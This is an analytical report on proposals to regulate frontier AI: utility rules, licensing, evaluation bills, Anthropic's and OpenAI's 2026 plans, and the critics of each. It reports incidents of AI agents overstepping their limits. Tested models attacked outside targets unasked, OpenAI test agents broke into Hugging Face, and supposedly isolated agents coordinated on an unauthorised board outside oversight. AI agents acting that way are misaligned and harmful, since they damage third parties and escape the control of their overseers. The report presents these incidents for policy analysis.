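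Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, published in July 2025, argues for regulating models as utilities. It compares them with electric infrastructure and opens with their dangers, including OpenAI's statement that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Those dangers are a reason to regulate developers, but not specifically as utilities. Setting a fair price for a model wouldn't stop it from helping someone make a weapon, and a duty to serve everyone could make that more likely.

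After DeepSeek's success, Sitaraman acknowledged in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that the model layer was more competitive than chips or cloud, but noted that even its newer companies were very well funded. He still recommended industrial policy, structural separation, non-discrimination, interoperability and a public cloud. In October 2026 he observed that the utility comparison had become more common, and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as seeing "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water".

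Two other proposals from 2026 borrow parts of utility law. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote *Slippery slop* after President Trump promised "tremendous self-regulation" by AI companies. In it, she urged Congress to consider breaking up companies that control a critical technology along with its inputs and distribution. She also called for mandatory testing and independent supervision, so her proposal addresses safety more directly than the 2024 article does.

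In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Its full title includes the words "Access" and "Nondiscriminatory Transfer". Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* suggests that truly independent agents could weaken the hold of large online platforms, for example by finding customers better deals elsewhere. If so, an AI company might want access rules imposed on those platforms while resisting them for its own models. None of these ideas is law as of December 2026.

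### Would utility rules slow innovation?

Goldstein and Salib argue that utility regulation would be a disaster for AI models, even if the market were a natural monopoly. Under such regulation, as they describe it, the government lets one company dominate and then regulates its price and quality. Officials rather than competing companies would in effect decide which improvements to pursue.

Goldstein and Salib also draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won the Nobel Prize in 2025. As Goldstein and Salib describe it, innovation is greatest when companies face enough competition to push them forward but still earn enough from a new product to justify the investment. They think the AI market may be near that point, because the leaders earn extra profit until followers catch up a few months later, and then have to innovate again. Goldstein and Salib would therefore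 do nothing about market power for now. Their argument is plausible, but they offer no measurement showing that the market is close to the best level of competition.

Narechania and Sitaraman focus on different innovators, the businesses that build on chips, cloud services and models, and expect utility rules to help them. Their main example is the internet, where rules kept the companies that carried data from favoring their own services, and websites and applications flourished.

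Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different things by utility regulation. Most of the tools Narechania and Sitaraman propose are meant to increase competition, and they do not propose giving one developer a protected monopoly. Goldstein and Salib accept that public options and similar measures fit their own reasoning better than managed monopoly does. They also limit their argument to models, and agree that chips and cloud look more concentrated. Their objection therefore applies most strongly to a commission that sets the price of a frontier model, and has little bearing on a non-discrimination rule for Amazon's cloud.

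Rules that help application companies can reduce the reward for building models. Suppose a new model costs $1 billion and would bring in $1.2 billion above running costs, of which $300 million comes from favoring the developer's own applications. A ban on favoritism would lower the return to $900 million, so the developer would not build the model. If favoritism brought in only $100 million, the developer would still build the model under the ban, and application companies would gain fairer terms.

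The telephone industry's experience supports a middle position. Prices fell and output rose under the FCC's equipment standard, but critics said the later rule on leasing local networks to competitors discouraged investment. A common API resembles the equipment standard because it lets others connect without setting what the developer earns. Forcing a developer to sell access to its newest model at a regulated price is closer to the leasing rule and is riskier for innovation.

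### Serving everyone and withholding dangerous functions

Very little of the 2024 article concerns catastrophic risk. Narechania and Sitaraman say their subject is market concentration and that they don't try to address every problem with AI. Their discussion of national security is mostly about fragile supply chains, outages and reliance on a single flawed model. They briefly discuss deliberate misuse, suggesting that the law could hold cloud companies and developers liable for what customers do, or require every user to have a license. Goldstein and Salib are sympathetic to concerns about human extinction but set them aside as a separate question.

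The two subjects are hard to separate when a developer has a safety reason to refuse customers. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Path to Astra* describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and OpenAI said it planned to widen access later.

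Narechania and Sitaraman want to prevent favoritism, including early access to a better model for selected customers. A security company that was not selected could complain that its competitors have a tool it cannot buy. The complaint would be stronger if OpenAI also sold its own security software.

Utility law allows a company to refuse customers who pose a danger. Under the old common law of carriers, a stagecoach company had to take any passenger who could pay, unless it had reasonable grounds to refuse. It could turn away someone who threatened other passengers, or anyone if the coach was full, but not a passenger it merely disliked. The Communications Act of 1934 likewise requires service "upon reasonable request" and prohibits only "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination. Narechania and Sitaraman say that access rules normally have "limited exceptions", but they do not set out what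 these should be for AI.

The carrier first decides whether to serve a customer, but a rejected customer can sue or complain to the commission. The commission can also review the carrier's published terms before it refuses anyone. AT&T's ban on harmless attachments shows why outside review matters.

Railroads have tested how far a carrier can go in refusing dangerous cargo. In the 1970s several filed terms refusing to carry radioactive materials as common carriers. Their regulator rejected the terms, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1979. Other federal agencies had already set safety rules for such shipments, so a railroad could not decide that cargo meeting those rules was too dangerous. In 2009 another regulator told Union Pacific to quote rates for carrying chlorine from Utah to Texas and Louisiana. The railroad had argued that the buyers could get chlorine from closer sources and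 that a long trip past large cities was not worth the risk.

Those decisions relied on detailed safety rules for the cargo. Advanced cyber functions have no comparable rules, so a commission reviewing OpenAI's refusal would have to judge the danger itself or defer to OpenAI. A utility commission that specializes in prices is badly suited to judging the danger, and deferring would give OpenAI an excuse to exclude competitors.

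A better arrangement would have a separate safety authority decide who may use the functions and under what precautions, and require OpenAI to offer them on equal terms to every qualified customer. The user license that Narechania and Sitaraman mention could serve this purpose, although they warn that such requirements can raise barriers to entry. The authority would also need the power to withhold a function from everyone, because even an honest customer could cause harm by accident. The Next Web reported that in British government tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed an attack on outside targets that nobody had asked it to attack in 29.2% of simulated runs.

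Even careful screening would admit some criminals and reject some honest companies. Suppose 5,000 security companies apply and ten are fronts for criminals. A check that catches 90% of the fronts and wrongly rejects 5% of honest companies would admit one front and reject about 250 honest companies. Rejected companies should be able to appeal, but OpenAI should not have to serve them while the appeal is pending, because a successful attack could not be undone. The delay would hurt honest companies, so the authority would need a short deadline for deciding appeals.

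A strict equal-access rule could also lead a developer to withhold a dangerous function from all customers. If OpenAI could not supply a hospital's security team without supplying every other applicant, it might keep the function for internal use, and defenders would lose a tool that attackers might eventually get elsewhere.

The same conflict arises in the cloud. Tech Policy Press criticizes Amazon for cutting off Parler, a social media service popular with Trump supporters, after the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Amazon had said that Parler could not effectively remove posts that encouraged violence. A duty to serve would make it harder for a cloud company to drop a customer over politics, but could also make it hesitate to drop one running a model built for hacking. If that customer had downloaded the model and removed its safeguards, the original developer could do nothing, and the cloud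 company might be the only business able to stop the customer.

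## The 2023 proposals to license frontier models

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. Within four months, Microsoft, a group of researchers and two senators published their own licensing proposals. Congress enacted none of them, and as of December 2026 no federal law requires a license to train or release a model. The objections critics raised in 2023 also apply to most later licensing plans, including Jayapal's charters.

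### Four versions of a license

Under Altman's plan, which appears in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, the agency could revoke the license of a company that broke the agency's safety standards. Before release, a model would have to pass specific tests, such as whether it could copy itself onto outside computers, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman proposed these rules for AI approaching artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and did not think the models of 2023 needed them.

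Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also testified, preferred an approach like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes a company prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency. She wanted existing regulators to set rules for risky uses of AI, such as those in elections, though she conceded that some AI tools might need a license. Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that rules about uses would be hard to apply because the same model can write a joke or a fraudulent election message. But she also couldn't picture a licensing scheme that would cover so much.

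Microsoft endorsed Altman's plan nine days later and extended it to data centers. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) proposed requiring developers to run their most capable models in separately licensed data centers. The operator would have to protect the models from theft and, for sensitive uses, know which customers had access. It might also have to report any customer using enough computing power to train a frontier model, which would help the regulator find unlicensed developers. Equipment on that scale is hard to hide. The machine Microsoft built for OpenAI in Iowa had more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips.

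Microsoft also sells computing power, so it could have gained from a rule that sent developers to licensed suppliers. It expected developers to have a choice of several suppliers, and its proposal would have let them qualify with their own data centers.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) treated licensing as the strictest of several options. Some of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper recommended that governments start by helping experts write safety standards and finding out what developers were building. An authority could later make the standards binding and fine companies that broke them. The paper reserved licenses for activities that might cause large-scale harm and that other methods could not control, and it warned that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive.

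They also distinguished a license to release a model widely from a license to develop one. A release license resembles drug approval, but it comes too late if someone steals the model before release or the developer causes harm by using it internally. A development license could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. American law already regulates some research this early. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections.

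Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the subcommittee that had heard Altman. The framework they released in September had the broadest scope of the four. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) quotes it as covering general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and models used in "high-risk situations (e.g. facial recognition)". A small company selling face-recognition software might therefore have needed a license even if its model was far from the frontier. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, commented that licensing AI developers would first require clear definitions.

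AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) summarizes the senators' conditions as risk management and audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, the framework would also have let private citizens sue AI companies that invaded their privacy or violated their civil rights.

| | Altman | Microsoft | Anderljung and colleagues | Blumenthal and Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a license | Work on models above a threshold | Training and deploying highly capable models, and running the data centers they use | Wide release of a frontier model, and possibly its development | Developing a covered model |
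| Coverage trigger | Training compute or, preferably, capabilities such as helping to create biological agents | Training compute at first, capabilities later | Possible severe danger to the public, with training compute as a first approximation | General-purpose models like GPT-4, and high-risk uses |
| Main conditions | Safety tests and independent audits | Notice of large training runs, internal and external testing, monitoring after release, secure data centers | Risk assessments, outside scrutiny, safeguards that match the risk, monitoring after release | Risk management and audits |
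| Licensing body | A new agency | A new agency | Left open | A new independent oversight body |
| Penalty | Loss of the license | Not specified | Fines, public naming, loss of the license | Private lawsuits; no fine specified |

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), but no licensing law followed. The researchers' idea of mandatory reporting took effect under an October 2023 order from President Biden, which required developers to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

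The proposals failed despite public support. Anderljung and colleagues cite a 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans favored government approval of certain AI systems before release, and a later one in which 70% did. But the developers changed their minds, and senators became more worried about losing to China. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", Tech Brew (2025) reported. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his earlier call for a licensing agency. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also urged a hands-off approach that day, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Microsoft still monitors its models for signs of high-risk capabilities, but under its own policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

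### The missing safety test

A licensing agency needs a way to decide who gets a license, but in 2023 there was no accepted test of whether a model was safe. Within days of the hearing, Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued that Altman's plan was not ready. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that evaluators lacked a robust set of methods. They cite a survey in which 98% of 51 experts agreed that leading developers should assess a model's risks before releasing it, though it is much harder to agree on which results should stop a release.

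*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues (2024), examines four popular tools: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It warns that a rule may not fit the harm that inspired it, and that a rule which serves one value may damage another. For example, a license for large models would do nothing about wrongful arrests based on face-recognition software, which doesn't need a large model. Keeping a model's parameters secret makes theft harder, but it also prevents many outside researchers from studying the model closely. Some harms need only a simple rule. When Hirono raised a fake photograph of Donald Trump's arrest, Altman suggested requiring labels on such images and agreed that this would not take a licensing agency.

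*An FDA for AI?* by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024) examines Marcus's comparison with the FDA more closely. It describes approval regulation as a system in which a product needs a government license that depends at least partly on required experiments, and finds that frontier AI fits this system poorly. The product is hard to define because a developer keeps updating a model after release and customers connect it to other software. Several companies may share responsibility for the result. The possible harms are also poorly understood and may spread far beyond the user. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, and think that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could remove some of the difficulties.

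Deliberate misuse is especially hard to test for. Suppose a model's safeguards have a one in 10,000 chance of failing each time someone asks for help with a weapon. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of seeing even one failure. If people make a million attempts after release, about 100 will succeed. Attackers will also look for the requests most likely to work, so the true failure rate may be higher than the tester's estimate.

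An agency therefore cannot guarantee that every licensed model is safe, but it can check whether a developer guards its models against theft, reports incidents and gives outside testers enough time and access. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends starting with broad safety principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and adding specific rules as good practice becomes clearer. The drawback is that officials would have the most discretion in the early years, when they know the least.

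### Who would staff the agency

That discretion is risky if the agency has few experts. Anderljung and colleagues expected a poorly staffed regulator to depend on the companies for information, which makes it more likely that the companies will shape regulation to serve their own interests (regulatory capture). They suggested precautions including independent experts, regular reviews of the rules, and a waiting period before former officials can work for a regulated company.

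Frontier developers can pay engineers far more than a government agency can, but an agency needs fewer engineers to test models than a company needs to build them. British government testers have since shown, in simulations with GPT-6 Astra, that officials can do demanding work of this kind. Outsiders can test a model without its safeguards before release only if the developer cooperates, and a license could require that cooperation.

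### Open-weight models

Microsoft's conditions would have ruled out open-weight release of any covered model, since they required licensed data centers and monitoring after deployment.

Altman wanted to exempt open-source projects, start-ups and researchers by setting the threshold above the models they work on. That exemption might not last long. Goldstein and Salib estimate that open-weight models are about six months behind the leading models, so if an agency set its threshold at the level of today's best model, open-weight developers would reach it in about half a year. The agency would then have to raise the threshold or block the release of those models.

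Anderljung and colleagues regarded open release as an important public good, but thought it might be prudent to hold back potentially dangerous capabilities until developers could release them safely. They compared this with security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. But software makers can usually fix a flaw within weeks or months, while nobody knows how long it would take to make a dangerous open-weight model safe.

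A license for closed models would not fully prevent copying either. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted it on public websites. The next month, a Stanford team spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, using answers from one of OpenAI's models. The imitation was not as good as the original, but the episode shows that a developer has little control over a model once its parameters leak.

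The case for restricting an open-weight model depends on how much the model increases danger. A model that repeats weapon instructions that are already easy to find increases it very little, and Anderljung and colleagues would judge the model by that increase. A ban would also have an economic cost, because free models limit what the leading developers can charge.

### Whether licenses protect incumbents

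Many people were suspicious because the companies themselves were asking for regulation. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large corporations ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them. A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more, as AT&T's protective box did.

Suppose a license costs $50 million a year in staff, tests and legal work, whatever the company's size. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25% of it on the license, while one with $100 million would spend half. If each otherwise earns 20% of revenue in profit, the license would reduce the large company's profit from $4 billion to $3.95 billion and turn the small company's $20 million profit into a $30 million loss. At that margin, a developer would need at least $250 million in revenue to cover the license from its profit.

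The agency could avoid most of this by running the tests itself and charging every developer 0.25% of revenue. The large company would still pay $50 million, but the small one would pay $250,000. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller developers, which would have a similar effect. Exempting small companies would be simpler, but a small company can build a dangerous model.

The choice of coverage trigger also affects who pays for compliance. Epoch AI estimates that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in two years, and a $10 million compliance cost would rise from 10% of the training cost to 80%. A trigger set at a fixed level of capability would therefore cover smaller and smaller companies. A trigger based on training compute would exempt those companies, but it would also miss models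 as capable as the ones the agency had licensed two years earlier. Microsoft and Altman both recognized this weakness in compute thresholds.

Companies can also capture a regulator in ways that have little to do with cost, such as pressing for standards that match what they already do or are so weak that the license reassures the public without making anyone safer. Officials who deal with the same few companies every week may come to trust them and take longer over a newcomer's application. Microsoft and Altman offered to help the government decide which capabilities should trigger a license requirement or which tests a model should pass. The government would have needed that help, but accepting it would have given the companies an early chance to shape the rules.

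The alternatives to licensing carry these dangers too. Companies can just as easily influence disclosure rules or audit standards, and they write voluntary standards themselves. But a licensing agency can keep a company out of the market entirely, so published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal matter more under licensing.

The capture argument succeeds against licenses that impose a high fixed cost on small developers or set conditions that only incumbents can meet, but not against licensing in general. If only developers who spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model need a license, a $10 million compliance cost is unlikely to decide which of them survive.

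### The 2025 Act

Two years after their framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would require the Secretary of Energy to establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Secretary would have 90 days from enactment to set it up, and the program would test powerful systems for dangerous behavior. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as Biden's order.

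Developers of those systems would have to take part in the testing. They would also have to hand over materials on request, which could include a model's code, trained parameters and training data, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A developer that did not comply could not deploy the system. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

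A year of violations at the minimum rate would cost OpenAI $365 million, less than 1.5% of its annualized revenue in March 2026. The ban on deployment would worry OpenAI much more than the fine. A developer with $100 million in annual revenue would owe that much after 100 days.

The bill does not set a minimum test result, so a developer that cooperated could release its model even if it tested badly. This makes the program weaker than the licenses proposed in 2023. The program partly answers the complaint that no agreed test exists, because the government would collect results before deciding what to require. Each year the department would send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight of advanced AI. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme and expects it to grow into active regulation.

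The same review notes that the bill provides no new money. The department would have to pay for expert testers out of its existing budget and protect any model parameters it collected. A thief who broke into its computers might get several companies' models at once.

The bill is not law as of December 2026. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on September 29, 2025, the day it was introduced. LegisLetter lists no later action, while The Lobby News' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists hearings by the Homeland Security committee. Neither tracker shows a vote. The bill will expire on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

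## What the developers themselves proposed in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. In September, one of its researchers resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes bills proposed in Congress to require a way of shutting down advanced models and to set guidelines for controlling AI agents. But the incidents added more urgency than new ideas. The FRONTIER Act's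 sponsors had released a first version on June 4, as Saxena reported, although the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) presents the act as an answer to OpenAI's escaped agents. Anthropic and OpenAI had also published their main proposals in June.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had previously asked mainly for laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might well have missed them. He had seen this problem in Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the compliance effort could easily go to things that turn out to matter very little.

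By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to a company summary also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei based his proposal on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test each frontier model, and the government could block or reverse its release. He thinks stricter rules may be needed if models come to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes.

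The details are in the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Congress has not enacted it as of December 2026.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. The financial thresholds partly address this criticism, because smaller companies would have no compliance costs. But a company with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget would also be exempt, however dangerous its model was.

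A covered developer would test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. It would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents to the government within 15 days. It would also engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review. Anthropic concedes that the evaluation industry is still immature.

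For enforcement, the framework offers legislators several options. In one of them, a government agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the model's safeguards.

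The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests ways legislators could limit this power, such as forbidding the agency to act on its own view of the risk or making it ask a court for every remedy.

Aviation law is stricter than this framework. An airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design, whereas a developer could release a model without waiting for approval. But in the first three situations, the framework would work somewhat like a license. A developer that skipped its evaluation could lose the right to release its next model even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

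### The October draft bill

On October 16 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing a draft bill to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays the report, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed an imminent and foreseeable risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to block the model, and no other federal agency or official could suspend one.

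Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment, which could be weeks after the first worrying test. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

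An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft bill represents the proposals in the June framework, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). But the bill gives the government much narrower power to stop a model than the framework does. Under the framework, a missing evaluation or a finding of significant risk could be enough, while the bill requires an imminent catastrophe.

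Anthropic's draft has two competitors. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports, and would have the department license the evaluators. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing a Senate bill, which sources said was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. On November 5, the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft. None of the three is law as of December 2026.

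### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's June blueprint would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the "primary institution" for overseeing AI, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion column *Of course the government should regulate AI*. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and mostly relies on voluntary cooperation. The center already has staff who work on testing models, but Congress would have to give it new powers before it could make a developer hand over or withdraw a model.

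The column warns that the industry could end up controlling the center, because nearly every AI company belongs to a NIST consortium on AI standards. Membership is weak evidence of control, since research universities belong too. A more serious worry is that an agency that needs companies' cooperation to run its tests may hesitate to confront them.

In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. This does not necessarily contradict Altman's 2025 statement to the Senate that prior approval of models would be disastrous, because a law can require tests and reports without requiring prior approval. In a Politico interview quoted in the column, Altman favored a "lighter touch regulatory stance" and said the world should accept some bad results for AI's benefits. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI objected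 to state AI provisions in Massachusetts that Anthropic supported. OpenAI's proposals are not federal law as of December 2026.

### Stop orders and licenses

A licensing law keeps a model off the market until the developer proves that it meets a standard, while a law that only provides for stop orders lets people use the model until the government proves that it is dangerous.

| | Who can stop the model | What someone has to show | While the question is open |
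|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release approval | The licensing authority, by withholding approval | The developer must show that the model meets the standard | Nobody outside the developer can use the model |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, possibly only through a court | The agency must point to a missing or flawed evaluation, or to one that found a significant risk | The model stays in use unless the law allows a temporary order |
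| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The department must show an imminent risk above the threshold | The model stays in use until the judge acts |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | The secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays in use until the secretary acts |

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence either way, as is usual with a new model. Suppose suspending a model costs its developer and customers $200 million a week, while leaving it in use would cause an expected $2 billion of harm a week if it is dangerous. Suspending it is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 10%. At 30%, leaving it in use costs an expected $600 million a week, three times the cost of suspending it, but a judge who required proof that the model was more likely than not to be dangerous would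 still leave it in use.

Licensing leads to the opposite mistake. If the chance of danger is 2%, a week's use of the model has an expected cost of $40 million and a week's delay costs $200 million, but the developer would still have to wait until the authority had finished its review.

Aviation law uses both methods. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the aircraft with an emergency order that took effect immediately and did not need a court's permission. The FAA needed evidence of danger to issue the order, but the burden then moved to Boeing, which had to satisfy the FAA that it had fixed the problem before the aircraft could fly again. The grounding lasted until November 2020. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX before the crashes, so licensing had not removed the need for a power to ground it.

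A power to act immediately is also easy to abuse, because officials could use it to punish a company they dislike. The Pentagon had already banned Anthropic in February 2026 when the Commerce Department ordered the company in June to get approval before foreign nationals could use its newest models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export-control law. The models were offline from June 12 to July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that House members of both parties had demanded an explanation because the government had given none.

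The June framework contains a workable compromise. In an emergency, the agency could suspend a model before a court reviewed the decision, but the suspension would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Based on the figures above, a mistaken two-week suspension would cost $400 million. A developer can recover from a loss that large, but nobody can undo the release of a biological weapon.

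### Critics of the draft bill

Most criticism of the October draft concerned how hard it would be to stop a model. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz), collected responses from people who had read the text. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the government would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not have to defer to its findings. The judge would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but would not be required to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Calvin added that the draft seemed to stop states from suspending models to protect their residents. He concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

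Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, published a reply, which Mowshowitz quotes and disputes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the standard can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He compared the procedure to how urgent workplace dangers are handled. Under federal workplace law, the government must ask a court to close a site that poses an imminent danger, and the court can act within hours. But federal mine inspectors can order miners out of a dangerous mine immediately, and the owner can challenge the order afterwards. An AI model that can copy itself or attack other computers is probably more like the mine, because even a short delay could cause serious harm.

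Critics also objected to the threshold. Mother Jones points out that a model likely to kill only a few people would not meet it, and that AI-powered fraud would not count at all. Mowshowitz argues that the attack on Hugging Face would not have met it either. In principle it might have, because the draft covers what a model could do next as well as what it has already done. But the Commerce Department would have struggled to prove that agents which had broken into one company were about to cause a billion dollars of damage.

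Cimino replied that the numbers came from existing California law and conceded that it was probably time to reconsider them. California uses them for a different purpose, to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for. A developer may leave a risk out of its safety plan if that threshold is too high, but when the threshold for stopping a model is too high, people go on using a dangerous model.

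Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, viewed the draft more favorably than most. He called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, and he liked its provisions for continuous auditing and for giving auditors information. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because the government would not license the auditors. He expected them to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The rule against tying payment to the result would not prevent this, because an auditor who is too strict can still lose next year's contract. The June framework had suggested rating evaluators and assigning the best ones to developers at random. Cimino wrote that Anthropic was still working on the problem.

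Critics also objected to the plan to override state laws. In June Anthropic had written that Congress should override them only if the federal law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law as a state legislator, argued that the draft fails that test because it is weaker than the framework and, in places, than existing state law. Cimino answered that the draft preserved state liability law and whistleblower protections. He also promised to clarify that states could still regulate evaluators and set rules on developers' ability to shut down a model. He noted that some members of Congress would not support an AI law that left states free to regulate.

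Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety. The draft fits that explanation, but it also fits a fear of arbitrary orders, which is reasonable in a company that had recently received one. Bullock similarly said that someone who cares about safety might still want weaker emergency powers if they did not trust the president to use them fairly. This is a good argument for letting a court review a suspension quickly, but it does not justify telling the court to weigh only the harm a suspension would do.

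### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Some proposals rely more on incentives than on orders. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests that the government authorize several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer that met a body's standards would gain protection from tort lawsuits seeking compensation for harm that customers caused by misusing its models.

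Ball doubts that a single government regulator could adapt fast enough. Competing bodies could try different methods, and the government would oversee them to keep them from competing by lowering their standards. He would certify companies rather than individual models, because developers change their models almost every week and older definitions of a frontier model can easily miss new kinds. For example, some thresholds did not cover the first models that reason at length before answering.

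Under a voluntary system, the companies least able to compensate victims have the least reason to join, so they may stay out. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of owing $5 billion because a customer misused its model. Protection from that liability is worth $50 million a year to the developer, so it will pay $20 million for certification. A developer with an equally dangerous model but only $500 million in assets cannot lose more than it has. Protection is worth at most $5 million a year to it, so it won't apply.

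Ball's protection would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face either, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out during a test and no customer was involved. That keeps OpenAI responsible for its own tests, but it also means the risk of another such attack gives a developer no additional reason to seek certification.

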